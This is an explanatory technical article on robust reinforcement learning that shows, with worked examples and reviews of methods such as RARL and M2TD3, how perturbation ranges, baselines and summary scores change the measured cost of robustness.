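# How evaluation choices hide or inflate the cost of robustness in robust reinforcement learning studies

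## What the cost of robustness is and how a study measures it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At every time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. The environment's dynamics map a state and an action to the next state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor slightly below one, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. A common test case is Walker, a flat two-legged figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its policy takes 17 numbers as input, the positions and velocities of the body parts, and sets six torques, one for each hinge, to make the figure walk forward.

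A policy trained in one environment fits that environment, and its return can collapse if, for example, a simulated robot's torso becomes heavier or the floor more slippery. Robust reinforcement learning trains policies to keep working under such changes, but a robust policy may get a lower return than an ordinary one when nothing has changed. This loss is the cost of robustness. Its reported size depends on both the method and how researchers set up the test.

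### The robust objective

Write J(π, e) for the expected return of policy π in environment e, and e₀ for the nominal environment, the unperturbed one that a standard agent trains for. Standard learning looks for the policy with the highest J(π, e₀). Robust learning fixes a set U of environments, the uncertainty set, and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{e \in U}\ J(\pi, e).$$

The inner minimum finds the environment in which the policy does worst, and the outer maximum finds the policy with the best worst-case result. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two versions of this problem in *RRLS*, a suite of robust learning tasks in MuJoCo. In the static version, one environment from U is used for the whole episode. In the dynamic version, an opponent chooses new dynamics at every step, after seeing the state and the agent's action. The two have the same solution if the uncertainty set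 is rectangular, meaning that the opponent's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another. Torso mass breaks this condition because it is the same in every state. So a policy trained on the dynamic version may not be the best one for a fixed change of mass.

Changes can enter at several points of the loop between agent and environment, and Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, sort them accordingly:

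- Observations: the joint sensors of the walking robot return noisy readings, so the policy acts on a slightly wrong picture of its own posture.
- Actions: the motors deliver a torque other than the one the policy asked for.
- Dynamics: the torso gains mass, the floor loses friction, or something pushes the robot.
- Reward: the learner receives a noisy score for each step.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust methods, give perturbation sizes for Hopper, a one-legged relative of Walker. Their settings include sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, a constant error of 0.05 on every actuator, and a 60-newton push on the torso that lasts 12 control steps and repeats every 250. They apply reward noise only during learning, because a trained policy no longer uses the reward, and they treat delay as a separate source of perturbation. Each such kind of change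 is a perturbation family, and the set of sizes it may take is the perturbation range.

### Three returns and one difference

Suppose a study tests a policy in the environments e₁ to eₙ. Three quantities describe the result:

- nominal return: J(π, e₀)
- worst-case return: the minimum of J(π, eᵢ) over the n tested environments
- average return: the mean of J(π, eᵢ) over the same environments

The cost of robustness compares two policies on the nominal return alone:

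$$C = J(\pi_{\text{standard}}, e_0) - J(\pi_{\text{robust}}, e_0),$$

where the standard policy is the best one available. An example with invented numbers, in which the test set consists of the nominal environment, a light torso and a heavy torso:

| | Nominal | Light torso | Heavy torso | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy | 5,000 | 3,800 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Robust policy | 4,400 | 4,300 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,900 |

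The cost of robustness here is 600, or 12% of the standard policy's nominal return. A reader cannot calculate it from the last two columns alone.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives bounds on a similarly named quantity, the "performance gap" between a policy and its own worst-case counterpart. In the table, this gap would correspond more closely to the standard policy's fall from 5,000 to 800, which measures fragility, than to the difference of 600 between two policies.

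The other cost is the number of samples needed to learn a robust policy. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies how many simulated samples a learner needs before its worst-case return comes within a margin ε of the best attainable. The number depends on how the distance between nominal and perturbed dynamics is measured. Under total variation distance, the robust problem never needs more samples than the standard one. Once the uncertainty level σ exceeds 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, it needs fewer by a factor of about σ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, that factor is fifty, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the chi-squared divergence, the robust problem can need far more samples than the standard one. This cost is separate from the loss of nominal return, so a robust policy could take few samples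 to learn and still give up a great deal of nominal return, or take many and give up little.

### Intrinsic cost and training shortfall

The definition of C leaves open why the robust policy earns less. One possible reason is that the two objectives conflict, so that even a perfect robust policy must sacrifice something in the nominal environment. Another is that the learning algorithm did a poor job. Let π* denote a policy that is exactly optimal for its objective and π̂ the policy that training delivers. (If several policies tie for the best worst-case return, take the one with the highest nominal return.) With every return measured in e₀, the measured cost splits as follows:

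$$\hat{C} = \underbrace{J(\pi^*_{\text{std}}) - J(\pi^*_{\text{rob}})}_{\text{intrinsic cost}} + \underbrace{[J(\pi^*_{\text{rob}}) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{rob}})] - [J(\pi^*_{\text{std}}) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{std}})]}_{\text{training shortfall}}$$

The intrinsic cost cannot be negative, because the best nominal policy is by definition at least as good in the nominal environment as any other. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses this inequality to bound how far a nominal policy can fall behind under the worst case. The training shortfall is the difference between how far the two learners fall short of their respective optimums, so it can be positive or negative. A measured cost can therefore be negative. When a robust policy truly beats the standard one in the nominal environment, the standard learner has failed to find the best nominal policy.

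In small problems a solver can compute both optima, and then the whole gap is intrinsic. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, did this for a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator either replaces the machine at a known price or keeps it running at a cost that is uncertain, within an interval that widens as the machine ages. They maximized a weighted sum of nominal and worst-case performance,

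$$\lambda P(\pi) + (1-\lambda) R(\pi),$$

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. Linear programming delivers the whole curve of policies on which neither quantity can improve without harm to the other. Judging by the limits of the axes in their plot, the nominally optimal plan has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28, and the fully robust plan 18.76 and 25.68. The robust plan would then be about 12% dearer if running costs turn out as expected and about 12% cheaper if they turn out as badly as the intervals allow. Better training could not remove that 12%, because the calculation involves no training.

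Linear-quadratic control, in which the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, allows the same kind of exact comparison. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the robust controller is the ordinary optimal controller for a system with more noise than the nominal model assumes. Preparing for that extra noise conflicts with the nominal objective.

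Nobody can compute the optimal policy for Walker, so studies with neural networks report Ĉ, the sum of both parts, which does not show how large each part is. The Walker training curves of Zouitine and colleagues, averaged over ten runs, are direct evidence that the shortfall is real. The standard learner improved steeply from the start, while one of the robust methods lagged well behind and stabilized only near the end of five million steps. Stopping training halfway would probably have changed the measured gap between the two methods.

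### How a robust policy trains

Researchers usually approximate the robust objective with a two-player game. The agent tries to raise the return, while an adversary, often a second neural network, tries to lower it by choosing perturbations within the uncertainty set. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL; Pinto et al., 2017), the adversary applies bounded forces to the robot's body at each time step, for instance to the foot of a one-legged hopper. The training data therefore concentrate on situations where the current policy performs poorly.

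M2TD3, a later method, trains a policy against an adversary that chooses physical parameters such as mass and friction. It learns a function that estimates the return from a given state and action under given parameter values. Training alternates between moving the adversary toward parameter values that lower this estimate and moving the policy toward actions that raise it. Zouitine and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods of this type can settle at points where the policy and the adversary have both stopped improving but have not solved the max-min problem. Settling at such a point is one way a training shortfall can arise.

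Domain randomization does without an adversary. Before each episode the simulator draws the environment at random from a range, often uniformly, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains on whatever comes up. The objective is then the expected return over the draws,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \text{Uniform}(U)}\,[J(\pi, e)],$$

with no minimum in it. A policy can do well by this standard and still fail badly in a rare corner of the range. Researchers often list domain randomization among the robust methods all the same, so a "robust policy" in one study may have pursued a different objective from a "robust policy" in another.

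### A study, step by step

The set-up that Zouitine and colleagues used for Walker is typical enough to follow from beginning to end.

Zouitine and colleagues began by choosing a base learner, the standard algorithm on which every robust variant builds. Three are common. PPO (proximal policy optimization) gathers fresh experience with the current policy and limits how far each update can move it. SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) also reuses stored experience, but it trains a policy without randomness and uses the lower of two value estimates to reduce overestimation. The study built every method on TD3 with the same network architecture. If the robust and standard methods have different base learners, the difference in return includes the difference between those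 algorithms. The base learner may also be somewhat robust itself, as earlier work has found for SAC with its bonus for randomness.

The next choice was the training range. For the hardest version of Walker, floor friction could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 4.0 (nominal value 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (nominal 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (nominal 3.93). The width of the range and the position of the nominal value within it are separate decisions, and the next section works out the effect of width on an example. Here, a uniform draw of friction lands above the nominal value about 85% of the time, so a policy trained with domain randomization spends most of its training on floors with more grip than the nominal floor, where a study would measure its nominal return.

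To test the policies, the researchers laid a uniform grid over the same three parameters and scored each policy at every grid point, keeping the parameters fixed throughout each episode. Other studies test outside the training range. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with link masses of 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal and action delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, then tested it at 1.5 times nominal mass and at a delay of 80 milliseconds. The test designer decides whether to stay inside the training range, how fine to make the grid, and whether to score the nominal environment separately. A uniform grid may not include the nominal point, and the cost of robustness can't be calculated without a nominal score.

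The baseline was TD3, trained in the nominal environment for the same five million steps as the other methods. Equal training steps are one way to make the comparison fair. Another is to put equal effort into tuning each method, because learning rates and similar settings that suit a robust variant may not suit the plain algorithm. Researchers choose how many settings to try for each method and whether to include simpler alternatives such as domain randomization.

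Every method then ran with ten random seeds, which fix the random draws of a training run, and each resulting policy played five episodes in every test environment. Chen and colleagues used five seeds and 20 episodes. The order of calculation affects the worst-case result, because taking the lowest return within each seed and then averaging over seeds generally gives a different number from averaging over seeds first and then taking the lowest. A study also needs a rule for choosing which policy represents a run, such as the last one or the best one seen during training.

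The last choice is the summary score. Nominal, worst-case and average return are the basic options, and Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a library for attacks on observations, add the median, the mean over the worst few episodes and the area under the curve of return against perturbation size. Comparison across tasks also requires a common scale, a normalized score. Zouitine and colleagues set TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1, so that their unit is the gain of one robust method over the baseline, however large or small that gain is in raw reward. Chen and colleagues use fixed reference returns for each task instead:

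$$S = 100\,\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

The reference returns are 1.63 and 4,592.3 for Walker, and −280.18 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. A loss of 600 in raw return is therefore about 13 normalized points on Walker but about 5 on HalfCheetah.

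## How the perturbation range sets the cost: a worked example

The nominal return that a robust policy gives up depends on how wide a range of perturbations it has to withstand. Three policies with invented returns are enough to show this. Let d ≥ 0 measure the size of the perturbation, for instance how far floor friction has dropped below its nominal value, so that d = 0 is the nominal environment. The policies earn

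$$A(d) = 100 - 60d, \qquad B(d) = 80 - 15d, \qquad C(d) = 60.$$

A, the best standard policy, is fast but fails easily when the floor gets slippery. B is slower and steadier. C shuffles so carefully that friction doesn't affect it.

### What the training range selects

Suppose a robust learner trains on the range [0, r] and always finds the policy with the best worst-case return. No policy's return rises with d, so each does worst at d = r. The learner picks A while 100 − 60r exceeds 80 − 15r, which holds up to r = 20/45 ≈ 0.44. It then picks B until 80 − 15r falls to 60, at r = 20/15 ≈ 1.33, and C beyond that.

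| Training range [0, r] | Policy selected | Nominal return | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below 0.44 | A | 100 | 0 |
| r from 0.44 to 1.33 | B | 80 | 20 |
| r above 1.33 | C | 60 | 40 |

The learner is perfect, so the whole cost is intrinsic. If two studies used this learner on this task, one could report no cost and the other a cost of 40% of nominal return, and both would be right about their own range. Within a band, the range hardly matters. For example, r = 0.5 and r = 1.3 give the same policy and the same cost. C also illustrates Xu and Mannor's complaint that worst-case analysis can produce a policy with mediocre performance under all possible parameters.

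The cost jumps because there are only three policies, and it would rise smoothly with a continuous choice. Suppose that for every slope s between 0 and 60 there is a policy earning 100 − (60 − s)²/90 − sd, with A and C at the two ends. The best worst-case choice for [0, r] is s = 60 − 45r, and the cost is 22.5r² until it reaches 40 at r = 1.33. At r = 0.2 the cost is less than one point, and doubling a small range quadruples it. A study with a narrow range could accurately report almost no cost, even though the cost would be nine times as large over a range three times as wide.

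Domain randomization maximizes the average return over the range, which doubles the thresholds. The average of a straight line over [0, r] is its value at the midpoint r/2, so uniform randomization selects the policy that the worst-case objective would select for a range half as wide. It keeps A up to r = 0.89 and B up to r = 2.67. At r = 0.6, a worst-case learner loses 20 in nominal return and a domain-randomization learner loses nothing. The difference comes from the objectives, but a study that lists both as robust methods could easily credit it to the algorithms.

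### What the test range shows

Now keep B fixed, as the product of training on [0, 1], and vary only the test range [0, t]. B's worst-case return minus A's is

$$(80 - 15t) - (100 - 60t) = 45t - 20,$$

and its advantage in average return, with perturbations spread evenly over the test range, is 22.5t − 20.

| Test range [0, t] | Worst case, A | Worst case, B | B's advantage, worst case | B's advantage, average |
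|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.25 | 85 | 76.25 | −8.75 | −14.4 |
| t = 0.6 | 64 | 71 | +7 | −6.5 |
| t = 1 | 40 | 65 | +25 | +2.5 |
| t = 2 | −20 | 50 | +70 | +25 |

The policies and the cost of robustness, 20 points of nominal return, are the same in every row, but the benefit that a study sets against that cost changes. Testing only up to t = 0.25 would lead to the conclusion that robust training hurts, while testing up to t = 2 would show a gain of 70. At t = 0.6, B has a better worst case but a lower average than the other policy, so which one ranks higher depends only on the choice of summary.

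A paper that reports one summary over one range therefore gives only one cell of this table. If the range is wide and the nominal return is missing, readers cannot see the cost of robustness. A narrow range around the nominal environment makes robustness look not worth its cost. In principle, a paper can easily avoid both problems by reporting the return at every tested d, starting with d = 0, so that readers can compute the summary for the range they care about.

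A mismatch between training and test range also changes the ranking among robust policies. At t = 2, C has a worst-case return of 60 and beats B by 10, although B was the correct policy for its training range, [0, 1]. Training on [0, 2] would have produced C. If a study trains one method on [0, 1] and another on [0, 2] and tests both at t = 2, the difference in their returns partly reflects that only the second was trained on the full test range. At t = 1, B beats C by 5.

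### A wider range can cost less

In the example above, the cost never falls as the range grows, but two more invented policies show that it can.

| | Nominal return | Worst case, small set | Worst case, large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy E | 5 | 4 | −10 |

D could be a robot that moves fast and shuts itself down at the first disturbance, whatever its size. E moves slowly and keeps going, which works under small disturbances but burns out a motor under large ones. Under the small set, E has the better worst-case return, 4 against 0, and choosing it costs 5 in nominal return. Under the large set, D has the better worst-case return, 0 against −10. D is also the best nominal policy, so widening the set reduces the cost to 0. Because the larger set contains the smaller one, the best attainable worst-case return can't rise, and here it drops from 4 to 0. The nominal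 return of the policy that attains it can rise or fall.

The cost is certain never to fall if each policy's worst-case loss is proportional to the range. Write the worst-case return as J(π) − rL(π), where J is the nominal return and L the loss per unit of range. Let π₁ be optimal for r₁ and π₂ for a larger r₂. Then

$$J(\pi_1) - r_1 L(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_2) - r_1 L(\pi_2), \qquad J(\pi_2) - r_2 L(\pi_2) \ge J(\pi_1) - r_2 L(\pi_1).$$

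Adding the two inequalities gives L(π₁) ≥ L(π₂), and substituting this into the first gives J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂). So the policy for the wider range has a nominal return no higher than that of the policy for the narrower range. A, B and C satisfy the condition, with L equal to 60, 15 and 0. D and E violate it. D loses 10 in both sets, and E's loss rises from 1 to 15.

Uncertain rewards satisfy the condition too. For a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the rewards, so doubling every possible deviation from the nominal rewards doubles the worst-case loss. In Xu and Mannor's machine-replacement problem, where only the running costs are uncertain, stretching all the cost intervals by a common factor could never reduce the cost of robustness. Here robustness acts like regularization, which subtracts a penalty from the objective, and *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues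 that the two are equivalent in general. When the dynamics are uncertain, a changed transition probability acts again at every step and the return is no longer linear in it, so the pattern of D and E becomes possible.

### An adversary with too much freedom

The cost of robustness depends on both the size of the uncertainty set and which changes the adversary may combine within it. The theory uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. In a robust version, those probabilities are known only to lie in a set. Much of the later work builds on results from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005).

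Their central tool is a recursion. Let P(s, a) be the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s, r(s, a, s′) the reward and γ the discount factor. The best worst-case value of each state then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a\ \min_{p \in P(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\right].$$

For each action, the adversary picks the distribution with the lowest expected value, and the agent then picks the action with the highest worst-case value. Repeating this update makes V converge. The update is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for any others.

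Iyengar's report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the earlier version of his article, contains an example in which this freedom makes no sense. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, blue or green in an unknown mix. Somebody draws a ball, and the player learns first whether it is green and later its color. Suppose that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue, and that a bet pays 90 if the ball is red. The chance of red is one third for every mix, so the bet is worth exactly 30.

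A rectangular adversary can use a different urn at each stage. For the first announcement it uses the urn with 15 blue balls, where the chance of "not green" is 45/90, or 0.5. For the second it uses the urn with 45 blue balls, where a ball that isn't green is red with probability 30/75, or 0.4. The chance of red is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the bet is valued at 18. A robust player offered a sure 25 instead takes it, giving up 5 points to guard against an urn that cannot exist. This loss is an intrinsic cost by the last section's definition, because exact optimization produced it, but it comes from how the modeler described the uncertainty.

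The same problem arises with torso mass in a simulated robot. A rectangular model lets the torso be heavy when the robot pushes off and light when it lands. Iyengar proves that if a policy always treats a given state the same way, it makes no difference whether the adversary must repeat its choice each time that state recurs. He concludes that rectangularity is no longer a problem for such policies. But the proof covers only repeated visits to one state. The adversary can still choose independently in different states, so the problem remains for both the urn and the torso.

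It also matters whether the dynamics are fixed once or can change at each step. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui considered the fixed (static) problem hard to solve, so they solve the changing (dynamic) one and use it as an upper bound on the worst-case cost. With discounting, the gap between the two shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows. Their policies depend only on the current state and the time. A policy with memory could infer which fixed dynamics it faces and adapt, and Iyengar notes that the best policy against a fixed adversary uses its history.

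Rectangular uncertainty in effect assumes that every parameter takes its worst value at once, which Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) consider rare in practice. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, they restrain the adversary by allowing at most D deviations from the nominal parameters. Setting D to 0 gives the ordinary model, and setting it to the number of steps gives the fully uncoupled one. If deviations are independent, a formula in the paper shows how large D needs to be. For 100 days, each with a 5% chance of being bad, it gives 11 or fewer bad days with 95% probability, whereas the uncoupled model allows for 100.

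Mannor and colleagues tried this on a shop that reorders stock every day for 100 days. The shop can hold 20 items and serves ten customers on an average day, but on a rush day 20 arrive at once. They computed policies for different deviation budgets and ran 100,000 simulated trajectories for each of three rush probabilities. A budget near the expected number of rushes performed about as well as the optimal policy that knew the rush probability, while budgets of 0 and 100 did worse. Because rushes occurred at random, the simulation measures average return under realistic perturbation and does not directly measure nominal return. It does show that planning for a rush every day can lose money even when rushes happen.

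*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares two shapes of uncertainty set on a numerical example. In its own model, called r-rectangular, a few underlying factors drive the transitions in all states, and the adversary perturbs those factors. In the alternative, an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transitions separately for each state. The r-rectangular model gave a less conservative estimate of the worst-case return, while the robust policies for the two sets performed comparably in the nominal environment. The paper suggests that the s-rectangular policy may sacrifice return under other possible dynamics to raise its worst-case return. Such a loss would lower the average return over a test range but would not change the cost of robustness, which compares only nominal returns.

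Making the adversary independent isn't always harmful. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that for r-rectangular sets, one may enlarge the set until the adversary is fully independent, solve that easier problem, and still get an optimal policy for the original one. For other sets, the enlargement can add impossible cases, as it did in the urn example.

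Researchers keep the rectangularity assumption mostly because the alternatives are hard to compute. When linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, the rectangular problem is solvable in polynomial time but the non-rectangular problem is NP-hard, according to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023). Mannor and colleagues prove that their own model is also hard when nature must fix its limited deviations in advance. Their tractable version lets nature respond to events as they unfold and lets the agent see each deviation after it happens.

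### Letting data choose the range

If the range matters this much, it needs a better basis than habit. Xu and Mannor complained in 2006 that uncertainty sets are often chosen by an ad hoc criterion. The classical answer is to estimate the dynamics from data and define the uncertainty set as all dynamics the data do not rule out.

Iyengar's construction works as follows. Count how often each next state followed action a in state s, and let p̂ be the resulting frequencies. Choose a confidence level ω, such as 95%. The set then contains every distribution p whose relative entropy to p̂, a measure of how far two distributions differ, is at most

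$$t_\omega = \frac{F^{-1}_{|S|-1}(\omega)}{2n},$$

where n is the number of observations of that state and action, |S| the number of states, and F the chi-squared distribution function with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. Nilim and El Ghaoui build similar sets from likelihoods, and warn that the seemingly natural alternative, a separate interval for each transition probability, can represent statistical uncertainty badly and lead to very conservative policies.

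Iyengar tested his sets on optimal stopping, where at each step the agent either stops and collects a reward or continues and incurs a penalty. Two of the three set-ups had 100 states and ten steps. He generated a random Markov chain, estimated it from a single sample path of a million steps, and computed robust policies for confidence levels from 5% to 95%. On the estimated chain, the nominal environment here, the robust policy for 95% lost about 15% of the optimal value. In the worst case, its value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. He attributes this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states. The policies are exact solutions, so poor training can't explain the 15% loss. He calls the experiments quite preliminary.

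Under this formula, the amount of data affects the size of the set much more than the confidence level does. A million steps over 100 states give about 10,000 observations per state. The radius is then roughly 0.0062 at ω = 95% and 0.0039 at ω = 5%, a difference of a factor of 1.6, while ten times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller. Two studies that both report "95% confidence" may therefore be using sets of very different size if they have different amounts of data. Iyengar expected nominal performance to fall as ω rises. It usually does, but D and E show that this isn't guaranteed when the dynamics are uncertain.

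Using a confidence region still requires choosing the confidence level, ω. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) treats this choice as a decision problem. For each candidate level, it evaluates how well the resulting policy would perform across many possible true probabilities, given that the estimate is itself random. The most cautious level is not always best, even when policies are judged by the worst case over true probabilities and the uncertainties really are independent. If the uncertainties are coupled and the model ignores this, a large set reduces performance more. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, avoid choosing a single range by describing the uncertainty with a series of nested sets, each with its own confidence level, so that likely and remote deviations don't have to count equally.

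Data-driven sizes need data from the system on which the policy will run. The MuJoCo studies have no such data. Their nominal environment is a simulator whose parameters the researchers know exactly, and either they or the benchmark's designers choose how far torso mass may vary, so the range has no confidence level attached to it.

### From solvable problems to trained networks

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), lecture notes that gather the main results of the field, covers only finitely many states and actions. Most of the calculations above have the same limit, and they describe optimal policies. A neural policy for Walker works with continuous observations, and nobody can certify it as optimal. The theory predicts how much performance a perfect learner would give up for a given uncertainty set, but not how much PPO or TD3 will give up.

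A performance shortfall of ordinary size can change the measured cost of robustness even when the training range stays the same. Suppose training on [0, 1] produces B but with scores 10 points lower at every d. The measured cost is then 30 instead of 20, and B overtakes A in the worst case only from t = 0.67 instead of 0.44. If the standard learner falls 10 points short instead, the measured cost drops to 10.

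For neural policies, the range also determines what data the learner sees, which the theory doesn't model. Zouitine and colleagues distinguish between methods that sample only the nominal environment and estimate the worst case mathematically, and methods that sample the whole uncertainty set. In their account, the first kind has stronger foundations but performs worse and generally doesn't scale to complex benchmarks. For methods that sample the whole set, a wider range could make learning harder and add to the shortfall. It could also supply more varied experience and help the learner escape a poor gait, which would raise even its nominal return. Theorems about optimal policies don't establish which effect is larger.

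By definition, no policy has a better worst-case return over a range than the optimal policy for that range, and this holds for trained networks too. If a network trained on a wide range has a better worst-case return over a narrow range than a network trained on that narrow range, and the gap is larger than noise, the narrow-range network has not reached its optimum. Testing every trained policy on every range therefore exposes some training shortfalls even when the true optimum is unknown. Longer training is a rougher check. If a gap in nominal return closes with more steps, it was partly due to insufficient training, but a gap that stays may be intrinsic or may come from a learner that is stuck.

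## Which perturbation ranges published studies used, and what changed when they varied

Four papers from 2017 to 2022 introduced methods that later studies still use as reference points, and each handled the perturbation range differently. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained policies against pushes and tested them on robots with a different mass or friction. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let an adversary tamper with the agent's actions. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) trained on three values of a physical parameter and tested on three others. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe,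 Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) introduced M2TD3 and tested it on the interval it had trained on. The table describes these original experiments, though benchmark suites re-tested some of the methods years later.

| Study | Training perturbation and range | Test perturbation and range | Runs | Nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Forces from a learned adversary; size not stated | Changed mass and friction, ranges shown on plot axes; also a newly trained force adversary | 50 | Yes, all five tasks |
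| Tessler and colleagues | Adversarial actions with strength α; 0.01 to 0.2 tried on Hopper, 0.1 used elsewhere | Masses absent from training; random actions | 5 | Yes, in plots |
| Mankowitz and colleagues | Three values of one parameter, e.g. 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a pendulum | Three unseen values, e.g. 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 | 5 | In plots, for two of nine tasks |
| Tanabe and colleagues | An interval for each of one to three physical parameters | A grid of ten values per parameter over the same intervals | 10 | Not in the main results tables |

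### Training on forces, testing on mass and friction

Pinto and colleagues wanted a policy that could cope with differences between a simulator and a real robot without anyone listing them in advance. They argue that listing every parameter that might differ is infeasible, but that the differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the contact points opposing motion. They therefore kept mass and friction at their standard values during training and had an adversary push Walker on both feet and HalfCheetah on the torso and both feet. The agent and adversary took turns learning, each against a frozen copy of the other. The base learner was TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a predecessor of PPO.

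In this design, the training range is the largest force the adversary may use. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. As the limit rises, the agent learns from worse trajectories, and a strong enough adversary can always stop it from doing the task. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the data and make learning unstable. They don't state the forces they used, so readers can't tell how close the experiments came to either extreme.

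A force limit also doesn't convert into a range of masses. One extra kilogram on Hopper's torso adds a steady downward pull of about 10 newtons and makes the torso harder to accelerate, whereas the adversary pushes the foot in whichever direction does the most harm at that moment. So there is no way to tell whether a given test mass lies inside or outside the training range. If a RARL policy loses nominal return, the force limit may have been larger than the mass changes required.

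In the original experiments, it lost almost none. The table shows the nominal return of each method's best policy and the cost of robustness calculated from that return.

| | InvertedPendulum | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1,000 | 5,093 | 358 | 3,614 | 5,418 |
| RARL | 1,000 | 5,444 | 354 | 3,590 | 5,854 |
| Measured cost | 0 | −351 | 4 | 24 | −436 |

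RARL's best policy earned about 7% more return than the TRPO baseline's on HalfCheetah and 8% more on Walker. If these gains are larger than the noise, they suggest that the baseline was poorly trained on those tasks. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL was ahead in the nominal environment on all four tasks other than InvertedPendulum, including Hopper and Swimmer, where its best policy was marginally worse. So part of the gain probably came from more reliable training, and on Hopper the variation between runs shrank markedly. These results are good evidence that an adversary can help a learner that gets stuck. They provide little evidence of how much return an agent gives up to withstand a given force, because the force is unknown.

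Recent work still uses the same split between training and testing. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trains against an external force and tests on both forces and mismatched mass, with domain randomization as a reference. It also notes that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the agent, which makes the disturbances too aggressive. Attack strength during training therefore depends on how fast each one learns as well as on the force limit.

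### One number for the strength of the adversary

Tessler and colleagues replace the force limit with a number α between 0 and 1, in two versions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the noisy version, the robot executes a blend,

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a,$$

where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. If torques run from −1 to 1, the adversary can turn a full torque of 1 into 0.98 at α = 0.01, 0.8 at α = 0.1 and 0.6 at α = 0.2. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues count it as a major advantage that the user has to supply only this number and no uncertainty set, though α still defines one implicitly. They concede that the method cannot handle every kind of worst case.

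"Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control" tested five values of α, the perturbation size, on Hopper, training each configuration using DDPG with five seeds. It then scored the final policies over 100 episodes, without an adversary, on masses not used in training. For the probabilistic version, the best α was between 0.1 and 0.15, and performance fell on either side. The noisy version showed no clear pattern, and slight changes in its settings could change the result radically. The sweep therefore supports a best α only for the probabilistic version on Hopper. Because it measures return at unseen masses, it doesn't give the cost of robustness at each α.

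With α = 0.1 carried over to other MuJoCo tasks, both versions beat plain DDPG in most of them, even without any perturbation. This seems to be partly because the adversary's interference added exploration that DDPG otherwise lacks. On Hopper, the probabilistic version trained without exploration noise still beat a baseline trained with it. The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart and the probabilistic version did worse than the baseline. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: they had tuned the settings on Hopper, and an adversary that is too strong can prevent the agent from balancing the pole. If either is right, the worse result came from the choice of α, and a smaller value might have avoided it.

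Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, used the noisy version with SAC as the base learner and varied α. In three MuJoCo tasks, they compared weak (α = 0.01) and strong (α = 0.2) perturbation with unperturbed training. In the training environment, weak perturbation kept the return at the unperturbed level, while strong perturbation lowered it significantly on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Between 0 and 0.2, the return generally fell as α rose, though not at every step. When they changed the mass in the test environment, strong perturbation improved performance on most tasks.

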